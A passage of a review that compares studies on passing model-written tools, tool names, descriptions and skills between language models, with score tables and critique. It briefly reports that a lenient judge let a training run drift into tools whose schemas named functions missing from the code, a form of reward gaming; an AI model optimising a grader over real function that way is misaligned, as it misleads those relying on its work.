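Only the small writer had special training, so the main result mixes the effects of training and size, but the 350M model's held-out scores allow a rough separation. When neither writer had special training, the 350M model scored 18 points higher with the 30B model's tools than with the 4B model's. Training the 4B model raised the score with its tools by 19.5 points. These results suggest that, without special training, the larger model writes better tools for new tasks, and that training made up the difference.

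Three further comparisons would show how far this explains the upward result:

- A 30B writer trained with SMITH would show whether the small writer keeps any advantage when both have the same training. It probably wouldn't keep all of it, because SMITH also helped other models. With tools of their own, Qwen3-8B improved from 72.2 to 81.7 on the held-out tasks and IBM's Granite-3.3-8B from 22.0 to 28.5.
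- An untrained 4B writer for the 30B consumer would show how much of the 6-point gain comes from training. Tam and colleagues ran this comparison for the 350M consumer only.
- The 30B model without tools would show whether either set of tools helped it at all. The untrained 4B model scored 55.7 on the held-out tasks by reasoning in words and 58.3 with its own tools. A stronger model might reason well enough in words to do better without such tools.

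Tam and colleagues also describe the judge inconsistently. In some places it is a regularly updated copy of the model in training, and in others it is a separate Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same model that later uses the tools. If the judge was Qwen3-30B-A3B, training rewarded the small model partly for writing tools that Qwen3-30B-A3B rated highly, which would give those tools an advantage with that particular model.

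The evidence suggests that a small model trained to write tools can match or slightly exceed a larger model without that training, mostly on tasks like those the small model was trained on. It does not support the broader claim that small models write good tools for large ones. The finding could still be useful to a developer who can afford to train a 4B model but not a 30B one.

### Which model should test the tools

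A strong tester may get right answers from a poor tool by guessing what a vague schema means or by correcting a badly formatted result. The writer would then earn a high reward for a tool that other models can't use. A weaker tester would expose the problem, so training with one might lead the writer to produce more general tools.

Tam and colleagues tested several versions of SMITH with parts removed or changed. The results are averages for the resulting 4B models.

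| Version | Tester | Training tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to write tools | 30B model | 77.4 | 59.4 |
| Trained only to write tools | 4B model | 73.9 | 68.8 |
| Separate models for writing and use | 30B model | 76.4 | 58.9 |
| Tester never updated | 4B model | 80.3 | 66.9 |
| No judge | Updated copy | 82.6 | 67.8 |
| One hidden question instead of 16 | Updated copy | 78.6 | 73.9 |
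| Full SMITH | Updated copy | 86.6 | 78.3 |

The first two rows fit the idea. With the 4B tester, the writer scored 9 points higher on held-out tasks and 4 points lower on training tasks than with the 30B tester. But the paper doesn't make clear whether the two versions also used different models to call the tools in the final evaluation. If they did, the difference may have little to do with training.

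Other results suggest that weaker testers are not always better. Tam and colleagues also trained a writer with the 350M model as the tester, then had the 350M model use its tools. The 350M model scored 39.1 on the training tasks, about the same as with the ordinary SMITH writer's tools. On the held-out tasks, it scored 30.2 with the new tools and 42.9 with the ordinary writer's. Tools tested on a 4B model therefore generalized better even when the 350M model used them. A very weak tester may fail with both good and bad tools, which would make the reward a poor measure of tool quality.

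Updating the tester during training also helped. The held-out score was 78.3, compared with 66.9 when the original 4B model remained the tester throughout. The best tester may therefore be about as capable as the writer, though these versions differ in too many ways to establish this.

Tam and colleagues conclude from the ablation that training one model to write and use tools works better than training two specialists. They compare the pair of specialists, which scored 58.9, with the writer that had a 4B tester, which scored 68.8. But the writer in the pair had a 30B tester, and the matching score for that writer is 59.4, so adding a specialist in tool use seems to have made almost no difference. The higher score of full SMITH is better evidence for joint training, although full SMITH also has a different tester.

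### Limits that Tam and colleagues state

The largest model trained in the study has 8 billion weights. The study leaves open whether the gains would continue, level off or reverse at 70 billion or more, and how much the results depend on the judge. When Qwen3-8B judged its own tools, its held-out score rose from 81.7 to 85.9, but its GQA score fell from 28.7 to 16.3.

Tam and colleagues didn't test skills or other artifacts made of several files, and they never saw the model write several tools at once or call several in one turn. They ran the generated code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits damage, but didn't rule out that hostile prompts could lead the model to write unsafe tools. They also didn't ask people whether the schemas were easy to read.

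### A cheap writer and three expensive consumers

*TimeEvo* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison without tools, which the SMITH experiment lacks. In this study, GPT-5.6-luna, a cheap OpenAI model not specially trained for the task, wrote tools for answering multiple-choice questions about time series, such as whether a set of measurements contains an anomaly.

The model first answers training questions without tools and sorts its mistakes into groups. For each group, it identifies a measurement that would have helped and writes a Python function to compute it. In one question, the average changed by only 0.025 between two stretches of data, which seemed negligible. The function showed that this was 10 standard deviations, and the model corrected its answer. The system keeps a library of these functions only if it fixes more answers than it breaks on separate validation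 questions.

Yang and colleagues then gave the libraries to three more expensive models. The scores are averages over ten tasks.

| Consumer | No tools | GPT-5.6-luna's tools | Gain over nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.6 | 66.1 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 66.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 57.1 | 65.4 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.6-luna (the writer) | 56.0 | 64.8 | 8.8 |

Of the 30 results for the three borrowing models, 29 were positive. This is good evidence that tools from a cheap model can help expensive ones, including models from another company. But although the expensive models were more capable in general, they were no better than the cheap one at these tasks without tools. Yang and colleagues also didn't have the three models write their own libraries, which might have helped them more.

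Some of the benefit came from labelled data. The tools for detecting anomalies contain small decision trees, sets of yes-or-no rules that the system fitted to the correct answers in the training set. The models without tools never saw those answers. Anomaly detection had the largest gains, 22 to 27 points, but gains on the other nine tasks still averaged 7 to 9 points.

### When a stronger model does worse

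Giving a weaker model's tools to a stronger one has worked less well on websites. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave five models tools that carry out sequences of actions in a browser. With tools written by GPT-5-mini, the stronger GPT-5's score on WebArena fell from 52.9% to 50.9%, while the weaker GPT-5-nano's rose from 24.4% to 28.6%. With GPT-4o's tools from the SkillWeaver project, GPT-5's score fell from 39.2% to 37.4%.

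Lou and colleagues also varied which model wrote the tools on two of the websites, using SkillWeaver's method on one and a method called WALT on the other. This experiment is especially useful because it gives GPT-5's scores with no tools, with tools written by another model, and with tools it wrote itself.

| Writer of GPT-5's tools | Shop administration site, SkillWeaver | Discussion forum, WALT |
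|---|---|---|
| No tools | 43.4 | 47.4 |
| GPT-4o | 42.9 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.8 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5 | 44.5 | 48.2 |

With GPT-5-mini's tools, GPT-5 scored 7.9 points lower on the forum than it did without tools, and 8.7 points lower than it did with its own. On the shop site, it scored 1.6 and 2.7 points lower. The forum has only about a hundred tasks, so a single score there has a standard error of about 5 points, and the losses on the shop site are well within chance. Still, GPT-5 scored lower with each of the four borrowed sets than it did either without tools or with its own.

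Lou and colleagues conclude that tools written by models help consistently only when the model using them is clearly weaker than the one that wrote them. The TimeEvo results are an exception if "weaker" means cheaper or less generally capable, but not if it means worse at the task without tools. SMITH's results don't clearly fit either definition, because the model that wrote the tools had special training and the 30B model that used them has no score without tools.

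What the tools do may matter as much as the size of the model that wrote them. A function that computes a greatest common divisor or a standard deviation gives a reliable result that even a strong model can use. A browser function fixes a sequence of clicks in advance, but a strong model may choose better steps after looking at the page. Good website tools can still help GPT-5. When Lou and colleagues gave it human-written functions that communicate directly with the sites, its WebArena score in that harness rose from 36.5% to 49.9%. It also did better with GPT-4o's browser functions after they were rewritten as text instructions, which it could follow in part or ignore.

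## How names and descriptions decide whether a tool can be used

In the SMITH experiments, the 350M model did poorly with the 30B model's tools, probably because it called them incorrectly. It saw only the tools' schemas, so it had to work out every call from names, types and descriptions. A tool with correct code is still useless to a model that can't work out how to call it.

### Wrong code, wrong schema, wrong reading

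A borrowed tool can fail because its code is wrong, its schema doesn't match its code, or the consumer misreads an accurate schema. Tam and colleagues' instructions for SMITH's judge include three examples, scored from 0 to 5, that help separate these problems.

| Tool | Code correctness | Code clarity | Schema quality | Schema matches code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit counter | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
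| Quadratic solver | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| General equation solver | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Both solvers are given the same equation, q⁵ + 21q⁴ + 44q³ + 45 = 0. The quadratic solver, the narrow tool mentioned earlier, takes three numbers, `a`, `b` and `c`, so a consumer that understood its schema perfectly still couldn't use it to solve a fifth-degree equation. The tool also loses points because its schema doesn't warn about this limit, although the name `solve_quadratic_equation` strongly suggests it.

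The general solver uses SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and can handle equations of any degree. Its only parameter is a string described as "The equation to solve", so the consumer has to guess the notation. If the consumer writes `21q^4` instead of `21*q**4`, SymPy's standard parser rejects the input. Another consumer might happen to use the right notation and get the right answer from the same tool.

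Published tools often have schemas that don't match their code. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examines 10,831 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside software. Thousands of them had descriptions that gave a parameter the wrong meaning or omitted what the tool returns. One tool rates how walkable an address is, but the description of its `format` parameter came from a film database and listed the choices "movie, series, episode".

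### How SMITH's schemas lost their functions

A mismatch between schemas and code made an early SMITH training run collapse. A program first checked whether each schema's function existed in the code and whether the parameters matched. The share of tools that failed this check fell from 34.9% at the first update to 2.6% at the fifth, then jumped to 23.9% at the sixth and 28.6% at the seventh. About half of the later failures were due to a missing function and the rest to mismatched parameters.

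In one case, the schema named a function `find_lcm`, for least common multiples, but the code did not define that function at its top level. The harness would have nothing to run when a consumer called `find_lcm`, even if the code contained a correct method under another name.

The new tester probably didn't cause the jump, although the training program had replaced the old one with a copy of the current model just before it. With tools that passed the check, the average score was still 5.26 out of 8 test questions, compared with 5.44 before.

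Tam and colleagues instead blame the judge, which in this run was a fixed 30B model. The checking program gave no reward to a tool whose schema named a missing function, but the judge only halved the tool's score. The judge's instructions also favoured descriptive names and code divided into several functions, but did not require any of these functions to have the name in the schema. The model writing the tools learned to produce elaborate sets of helper functions, and the schema's name stopped matching any of them.

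The paper gives two conflicting accounts of how the judge's leniency did harm. In the first, a broken tool with a judge score of 0.4 earned a reward of 0.2, because the judge's score counted at half weight, and this reward encouraged more broken tools. In the second, the program discarded broken tools before the judge scored them, and the judge's scores only encouraged the elaborate style in tools that passed. The second account is more plausible because the average reward was at least 1.4 in the updates around the collapse, so a tool earning 0.2 would rarely have beaten the other attempts in its group.

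Tam and colleagues cut the judge's score for a missing function to 0, told the judge to look for the function's name in the code before assessing anything else, and added two examples of bad tools to its instructions. They recommend tracking each type of failure separately, since the average reward was still rising at the fifth update.

A developer can run the same check on borrowed tools before giving them to any consumer. The check won't catch a description that misstates what the code does, like the one from the film database.

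### Choosing names that a model finds familiar

Small models sometimes call a tool that sounds right but isn't on the list, even when a suitable tool is there under another name. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, propose changing the names to suit the model. Their method, PA-Tool, requires no training and works as follows:

1. Show the model a tool's description and ask it to suggest a name. Do this 32 times, with some randomness so that the answers vary.
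2. For each suggestion, count how many of the others are nearly identical. Two names qualify if the number of single-character edits between them is at most 20% of the length of the longest suggestion.
3. Choose the name with the highest count, which the paper calls its *peakedness*. If there is a tie, choose the name closest to the model's answer without randomness.

The peakedness of a name sᵢ is the number of other suggestions sⱼ for which d(sᵢ, sⱼ) ≤ 0.2 × ℓ, where d is the number of edits and ℓ is the length of the longest suggestion. If the longest suggestion has 15 characters, names up to three edits apart count as similar. The method renames parameters in the same way and leaves all descriptions unchanged.

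For a tool originally called `DietTool`, the suggested names included `diet_tracker` five times and `diet_insights` four times. PA-Tool chose `diet_insights`, which had a peakedness of 4. The paper attributes this choice to a tighter cluster of similar names, but by its formula `diet_tracker` would also score at least 4, because each of its five copies matches the other four.

The idea comes from research on detecting test questions that have leaked into training data. A model's output tends to vary little when it reproduces text it has seen often, so consistent suggestions may indicate a familiar name. When Lee and colleagues repeatedly trained four models on tool schemas, peakedness increased by up to 25.8%.

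The main test of PA-Tool used MetaTool, a benchmark with 4,287 questions and 199 tools. The largest gain was for Llama3.2-3B, a Meta model with 3 billion weights, whose accuracy at recognizing when no available tool fits rose from 43.6% to 60.6%. The larger Llama3.1-8B made 80% fewer calls to nonexistent tools. Its success rate on whole customer-service tasks, which require much more than choosing a tool, rose only from 9.7% to 11.1%.

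A harness can also prevent calls to nonexistent tools by restricting the model's output to the names on the list. On another benchmark, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in choosing tools from 49.5% to 78.1%, while PA-Tool raised it to 55.2%. But the restriction made Qwen2.5-3B worse at recognizing when no tool fits. Its accuracy on that task fell from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because the restriction pushed it towards naming a tool.

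### Using names chosen for another model

Lee and colleagues also gave two Llama models the names that PA-Tool had chosen for other models. A model can't call a tool without a schema, so the baseline here is the original schemas rather than no artifact. The last column is the simple mean of the four tests.

| Consumer | Names chosen for | Similar tools | User scenarios | No suitable tool | Several tools | Mean |
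|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | Original names | 55.0 | 58.6 | 43.6 | 79.1 | 59.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 58.4 | 60.2 | 67.6 | 79.3 | 66.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 61.6 | 59.3 | 65.5 | 80.7 | 66.8 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 63.3 | 65.9 | 67.5 | 82.7 | 69.9 |
| | Itself | 65.7 | 67.7 | 60.6 | 80.5 | 68.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Original names | 61.5 | 73.9 | 53.5 | 78.7 | 66.9 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 68.9 | 78.2 | 54.7 | 82.5 | 71.1 |
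| | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6 | 77.4 | 54.1 | 83.1 | 71.1 |
| | Llama3.2-3B | 69.2 | 79.2 | 51.2 | 85.7 | 71.3 |
| | Itself | 70.4 | 79.9 | 66.0 | 88.3 | 76.2 |

Models did better with tool names chosen for another model than with the original names in 23 of 24 comparisons. For example, names chosen for Qwen2.5-7B raised Llama3.1-8B's score on telling similar tools apart by 8.1 points, and names chosen for Llama3.1-8B itself would have added only 0.8 more.

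Borrowed names did worse than the consumer's own names in 19 of the 24 cases. Llama3.1-8B gained about 4 points on average from borrowed names and 9 from its own. Most of the difference comes from the test with no suitable tool, where its own names raised its score by 12.5 points and borrowed names hardly changed it. Llama3.2-3B did better on that test with every borrowed set than with its own.

Names from two 3-billion-parameter models helped Llama3.1-8B about as much as names from a 7-billion-parameter model. This is a small case of upward transfer from smaller models to a larger one, though they supplied only a list of names.

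Some of the improvement probably comes from names that are clearer to everyone. The original list included brand names such as Figlet, a tool that turns text into decorative lettering. PA-Tool renamed it `ascii_converter`. Two people with software engineering backgrounds also renamed the tools by hand. Llama3.1-8B averaged 74.6% with their names, close to the 76.2% it reached with its own. But Llama3.2-3B averaged only 61.8% with the human names, so familiarity may have mattered more for this model.

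### Rewriting the descriptions

PA-Tool changes names and keeps the descriptions. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) do the reverse in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*. Their method, Trace-Free+, trains Qwen3-4B-Instruct to rewrite descriptions.

One tool finds the year a scientific work appeared. An agent asked about Newton's law of gravitation entered "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title. When the tool's description specified the full title, the agent entered the title of Newton's book, *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, and the call succeeded.

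To create training data, Guo and colleagues had an agent attempt questions using 991 tools, extracted general rules from its mistakes, and used a language model to write improved descriptions. The 4B model learned to reproduce these descriptions. The share of its examples that included a summary of the agent's attempts fell from 90% early in training to 10% later. The trained model can therefore rewrite a new tool's description from its schema, without calling the tool.

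The main consumer was GPT-4.1, and the second was an untrained copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of questions for which every step succeeded. None of the tools in these tests appeared in the training data.

| Consumer | Test | Original descriptions | Rewritten | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | StableToolBench, one step | 59.2 | 60.7 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | StableToolBench, several steps | 33.5 | 44.6 | 11.1 |
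| GPT-4.1 | RestBench, film database | 49.5 | 74.9 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | RestBench, music service | 34.9 | 49.3 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | StableToolBench | 37.4 | 40.1 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | RestBench | 54.1 | 62.1 | 8.0 |

The rewritten descriptions helped both models that used them, even though GPT-4.1 is much stronger than the 4B model that wrote them and comes from a different family. Qwen3-4B's gain on StableToolBench is about 7% of its original score, not the 10.7% printed in the paper. On the Berkeley function-calling benchmark, the descriptions also improved the scores of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on both sets of questions, but only by 0.3 to 2.4 points.

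These gains are all relative to the original descriptions. The experiments included no comparison with descriptions that each consumer wrote for itself, so they can't show how much a closer fit would add.

A rewriter that never calls the tool may also invent rules, and Guo and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. The walkability tool's original description asked for a URL-encoded address, with spaces and symbols converted for use in a URL. The rewritten description forbids URL encoding. Guo and colleagues count this as a correction, but the schema alone doesn't show which version is right. If the new rule is wrong, a model that follows the description will call the tool incorrectly.

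### What is general and what is fitted

Names and descriptions can partly substitute for each other. In *Live API-Bench* (2025), replacing all function and parameter names with uninformative ones lowered performance by only 3% for a set of tools with detailed descriptions. For two sets of generic tools that were harder to describe, the same change reduced performance to nearly zero.

Small models seem to rely heavily on tool names even when the descriptions are intact. In Lee and colleagues' tests, spelling errors in the names lowered Llama3.1-8B's accuracy in choosing tools from 58.1% to 37.1%, and reversed or random names lowered it to 31.9%. Swapping the names between tools lowered it only to 48.6%, even though every tool then had a misleading name. The model apparently chose more accurately when tools had realistic but wrong names than when they had meaningless ones.

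Part of this dependence comes from training on particular tools. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, found that unfamiliar changes to tool lists lowered a trained agent's accuracy by nearly 25%, although the tasks stayed the same. They recovered 10.5% by replacing tool names with neutral labels such as `function_01` and penalizing the model for treating equivalent tools differently in two versions of the list. A model trained this way should be better at using tools written by another model, because it has to choose tools by their descriptions.

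Larger models benefit less from PA-Tool on average, and schemas aren't always the main obstacle. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models and found that misleading or incomplete tool results caused more trouble than altered names and descriptions.

Any model using a tool needs to know what the tool does, which values it accepts and when to use something else, and good descriptions of these helped every model that used them in the Trace-Free+ tests. Names chosen for one model can also help another, but for Llama3.1-8B a bit more than half of the possible gain depended on having names chosen for that model. PA-Tool took at most 16 seconds to rename all the tools in a benchmark. A developer can therefore share the code and descriptions among several models, and have the harness translate between the original names and the names chosen for each model.

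## Written skills passed between model families

Unlike a tool, a written skill leaves the work to the model using it, so instructions that suit one model might be too difficult for a weaker one or hold back a stronger one. In 2026, several groups tested this by having models write skills from experience and giving those skills to other models, often from other companies.

### How a model develops a skill

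Simply asking a model to write down a good procedure achieves little. In *CoEvoSkills*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 85 tasks from fields such as finance and cybersecurity. It solved 30.6% of them without skills, 32.0% with skills it wrote in one pass, and 71.1% with skills it had repeatedly tested and revised.

WikiSkill, the method of Tang and colleagues, relies on a similar cycle. The model starts with no skills and goes through up to eight rounds of the following steps:

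1. The model attempts the training tasks with its current skills in its instructions.
2. It reads up to eight of the resulting trajectories, at most five failures and three successes. It records recurring mistakes and useful strategies in a set of notes, the wiki.
3. It proposes one change, either a new skill or an edit to an existing one. It can consult the wiki, which lists earlier proposals and their results, and open any trajectory from the latest round.
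4. The system tests the changed skills on separate validation tasks. It keeps the change only if the score is higher than the best so far, and otherwise restores the previous skills. The wiki stays as it is in both cases.

Qwen-3.6-27B got stuck in loops on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. It kept picking up an object, examining it and putting it back. Its first proposal, a skill for goal-directed action, didn't raise the validation score, so the system rejected it. Its next proposal contained a more specific rule, never to return an item to the place it came from, and passed. Three rounds later, the model added a rule to perform each type of operation only once per item.

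On average, two or three of the eight proposals pass. The wiki helps because it records lessons from the rejected ones. Across four benchmarks, Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 40.4% with no skills, 48.7% with skills developed without a wiki, and 63.7% with the full method.

A useless edit can pass the validation test by luck. SealQA, the benchmark for web search, has only 10 validation tasks, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 10 points. Tang and colleagues therefore ran the whole process three times for each model and averaged the results on separate test tasks.

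### Three writers and five consumers

Tang and colleagues then gave other models the skills written by Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.6-27B and Gemini-3.5-Flash. These three writers also served as consumers, along with Qwen-3.5-9B and Google's Gemma-4-31B. The benchmarks were ALFWorld, SealQA, LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics), SpreadsheetBench, and OfficeQA (questions about long historical Treasury bulletins).

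The table below counts only borrowed skills. Each comparison is one consumer on one benchmark, and the gains are simple means in percentage points.

| Writer | Better than no skill | Mean gain over nothing | Better than the consumer's own | Mean gain over its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 15 of 20 | 11.2 | 5 of 19, 1 tie | −7.6 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 18 of 20 | 17.5 | 10 of 19, 1 tie | 2.0 |
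| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 16 of 16 | 17.0 | 8 of 16, 1 tie | 2.0 |

Some comparisons are missing because Gemini-3.5-Flash never wrote a skill for ALFWorld. It solved all 18 validation tasks at the start, so the process stopped.

Most skills borrowed from another model worked better than no skills, including those that a 4-billion-parameter model wrote for much larger models. Compared with skills a model developed for itself, those from the 4B model usually worked less well, and those from the two stronger writers were about as likely to work better as worse.

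The average loss of 7.6 points with the 4B model's skills comes almost entirely from spreadsheets, where those skills held stronger models back. On the other four benchmarks, models scored only 0.4 points lower on average with its skills than with their own. In five cases, models did no better with its skills than with no skill, but in three of those the gap was about a point or less.

The results for LiveMath were the most favourable to borrowing:

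| Consumer | No skill | Own skills | 4B model's skills | 27B model's skills | Gemini's skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 29.1 | 49.7 | – | 59.7 | 62.6 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 28.2 | 56.3 | 61.0 | 59.1 | 53.0 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 33.9 | 61.9 | 62.6 | – | 65.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 33.9 | 56.7 | 73.1 | 73.7 | 61.8 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 33.0 | 72.6 | 67.5 | 73.9 | – |

Gemma-4-31B scored 39 points higher with the 4B model's skills than with no skill, and 16 points higher than with skills it wrote itself. The 4B model scored only 49.7% with the same skills.

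On this benchmark the models have no tools and answer each question in a single step. Without skills, all five score between 28% and 34%, whatever their size. The writers had only 35 training questions and 18 validation questions to learn from. Gains this large from so few questions may come partly from advice on how the questions and their wrong options work, which any model could use.

Borrowed skills beat the consumer's own in 10 of 12 comparisons on LiveMath and 5 of 6 on ALFWorld, but in only 1 of 12 on SealQA and 1 of 12 on OfficeQA. Results on spreadsheets were evenly split. These comparisons are not independent, because if a consumer's own skill is unusually poor, every borrowed one looks good by comparison. That may have happened with Gemma-4-31B on LiveMath. Many of the differences are also small. SealQA has 85 test tasks, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about 5 points,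 and nearly all the losses there were smaller than that.

Tang and colleagues emphasize that borrowed skills can outperform a model's own, as they did in 23 of the 54 comparisons. This result is much weaker than the improvement over using no skill, which held in 49 of 56 comparisons.

### Four more studies with both baselines

Four other studies report enough scores to calculate both gains. They differ in what they pass on, from single rules to whole folders.

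*RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) turns failures into short if-then rules for using tools. In one example, an agent had to count the letters, excluding the first and last, in the first name of Viacheslav I of Kiev's maternal grandfather. It queried a genealogy tool for the maternal grandfather directly, and the tool returned "no data found". The resulting rule is to work through the intermediate relatives, such as the mother, one at a time.

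The system keeps a rule only if adding it improves the result on the question that prompted it. It then shortens the collection by removing or generalizing rules to reduce a total cost:

cost = α × (total length of the rules) − [k ln p + (n − k) ln(1 − p)]

Here n is the number of recorded failures, k is the number that the rules correct, p = k/n, and α sets the penalty for length. If the rules correct 80 of 100 failures, the second part of the cost is 50.0, and if they correct 90, it is 32.5. A rule that corrects those 10 extra failures is therefore worth keeping if its length adds less than 17.5. The formula would also give a low cost to rules that correct almost nothing, but the search starts from a full set that already corrects many failures.

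Gao and colleagues passed rules in both directions between the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o. They tested the rules on ToolHop, which needs several tool calls per question, and on the Berkeley function-calling benchmark.

In CoEvoSkills, a skill is a folder of instructions and scripts. One copy of a model writes the skill, and a separate copy, which can't see it, writes tests for the skill's results. When these tests pass, the system runs the task's hidden official tests and reveals only whether the skill passed. GPT-5.2 used skills that Claude Opus 4.6 had developed this way, and also used its own.

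Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch2Skill*, had a model try several possible next steps from the same point in a task. Comparing these branches shows which decision led to failure, whereas in a single failed attempt many later steps only repeat the first mistake. In the main experiments GPT-5.5 wrote all the skills, whichever model had made the attempts, so a model's "own" skill means one based on its own attempts.

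*Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied questions about images that a model can answer only by writing a program, such as how many pixels a photograph has been shifted. These programs often contain errors that give no warning. For instance, in a common image format, subtracting a brightness of 16 from one of 10 gives 250 instead of −6. The model reruns its failed programs to find such errors and records the fixes as written skills, with up to six skills of 250 words for each of 30 kinds of question. The strongest model in this study was GPT-5.6-luna.

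| Study and test | Consumer | Source of borrowed skills | No skill | Own | Borrowed | Gain over nothing | Gain over its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, ToolHop | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 | 58.1 | 60.3 | 57.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |
| | Llama 3.2 | GPT-4o | 26.5 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Gao and colleagues, Berkeley | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 | 71.6 | 76.4 | 75.6 | 4.0 | −0.8 |
| | Llama 3.2 | GPT-4o | 50.1 | 56.6 | 52.4 | 2.3 | −4.2 |
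| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.6 | 69.8 | 65.0 | 35.4 | −4.8 |
| Ren and colleagues, LiveMath | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4's attempts | 37.6 | 60.5 | 56.5 | 18.9 | −4.0 |
| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4's attempts | 14.7 | 40.3 | 36.3 | 21.6 | −4.0 |
| Ren and colleagues, spreadsheets | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4's attempts | 41.8 | 77.5 | 73.6 | 31.8 | −3.9 |
| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4's attempts | 36.1 | 49.3 | 46.8 | 10.7 | −2.5 |
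| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | 11.1 | 30.6 | 34.5 | 23.4 | 3.9 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.6-luna | 11.1 | 30.6 | 17.9 | 6.8 | −12.7 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen3.5-27B | 27.7 | 46.5 | 45.0 | 17.3 | −1.5 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-5.6-luna | 27.7 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 13.1 | −5.7 |
| | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.6-luna | 32.6 | 55.9 | 40.3 | 7.7 | −15.6 |

Models did better with borrowed skills than with no skill in 13 of these 14 comparisons, but better than with their own skills in only 2, once by just 0.2 points. Where borrowed skills did worse than the model's own, most of the gaps were under 6 points, far smaller than the gains over using no skill. The EvoMoSkill tests showed the same pattern.

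Only GPT-4o's score on ToolHop was lower with a skill than without one, by less than one question in a test of 70. Gao and colleagues also gave both sets of rules to Llama 4 and OpenAI's o1-mini, which together averaged a gain of 2.7 points from each set. The failures of Llama 3.2 were as useful to these models as those of the much stronger GPT-4o, although gains this small are uncertain with so few questions.

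The large gain in CoEvoSkills calls for more caution because Zhang and colleagues develop each skill on the task that later tests it, and stop once the hidden tests pass. A borrowed skill may therefore contain a worked solution to that task instead of a method for similar ones. Five more models gained 36 to 44 points from Claude Opus 4.6's skills, but had no skills of their own for comparison. WikiSkill is a harder test of transfer because its test tasks are new to both the model that writes the skills and the model that uses them.

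Yang and colleagues' results are the least affected by chance because each score covers 3,000 test questions. Qwen3.5-9B did better with the 27B model's skills than with its own, but much worse with GPT-5.6-luna's. On questions about colour, GPT-5.6-luna's skills lowered the 27B model's score from 32.4% to 24.4%.

### Whose attempts and whose writing

A skill depends on both the attempts that show what goes wrong and the model that turns them into instructions. In WikiSkill, each model writes skills from its own attempts. With Branch2Skill, researchers can vary the attempts and the writing model separately.

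In the four comparisons above, GPT-5.5 wrote all the skills, and only the source of the attempts changed. Consumers kept 81% to 89% of their gain when the attempts came from GPT-5.4 instead of from the consumers themselves. So most of what GPT-5.5 learned from GPT-5.4's mistakes also applied to a stronger and a weaker model, at least among one company's models.

Ren and colleagues also varied which model wrote the skill while keeping each consumer's own attempts fixed, testing all 25 pairs of five consumers and five writers. On LiveMath, GPT-5.5 wrote the best skill for every consumer, by 2.8 to 9.3 points. The writer mattered less on SearchQA, where models answer questions from noisy search results. GPT-5.5 scored 83.9% there with a skill it had written and 84.1% with one from the smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

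A strong writer is useful for difficult material, but Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, found that weaker models' attempts were a better source for skills. They built a benchmark of 382 workplace tasks, such as processing documents and querying databases, and developed skills from different models' attempts. Separate agents rewrote the skills, so the models being compared supplied only the attempts.

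Skills based on one model's trajectories led to test scores between 36.0% and 59.4%, and weaker models tended to be better sources. Belikova and colleagues suggest that imperfect attempts contain more useful information. Skills based on a mixture of models reached 73.1%. A mixture makes it easier to distinguish common difficulties from behavior peculiar to one model. However, the mixture included trajectories from all the models, so it probably also covered the mistakes of the models using the skills, which would give it an advantage over most single sources.

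In WikiSkill, Gemini-3.5-Flash got a perfect validation score on ALFWorld, so it had no mistakes to learn from and wrote no skill. It still solved only 85.9% of the test tasks. With a skill that the weaker 4B model had written from its own mistakes, it solved 87.3%. The difference is two tasks out of 134, so it could be chance.

Developers can also deliberately have a strong model write advice based on a weak model's failures. Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026), in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, ran four small Qwen and Gemma models with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem at length before answering. They collected the cases where reasoning changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. GPT-5.4-mini explained each case, and GPT-5.4 condensed the explanations into short advice that the small model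 could use without the lengthy reasoning.

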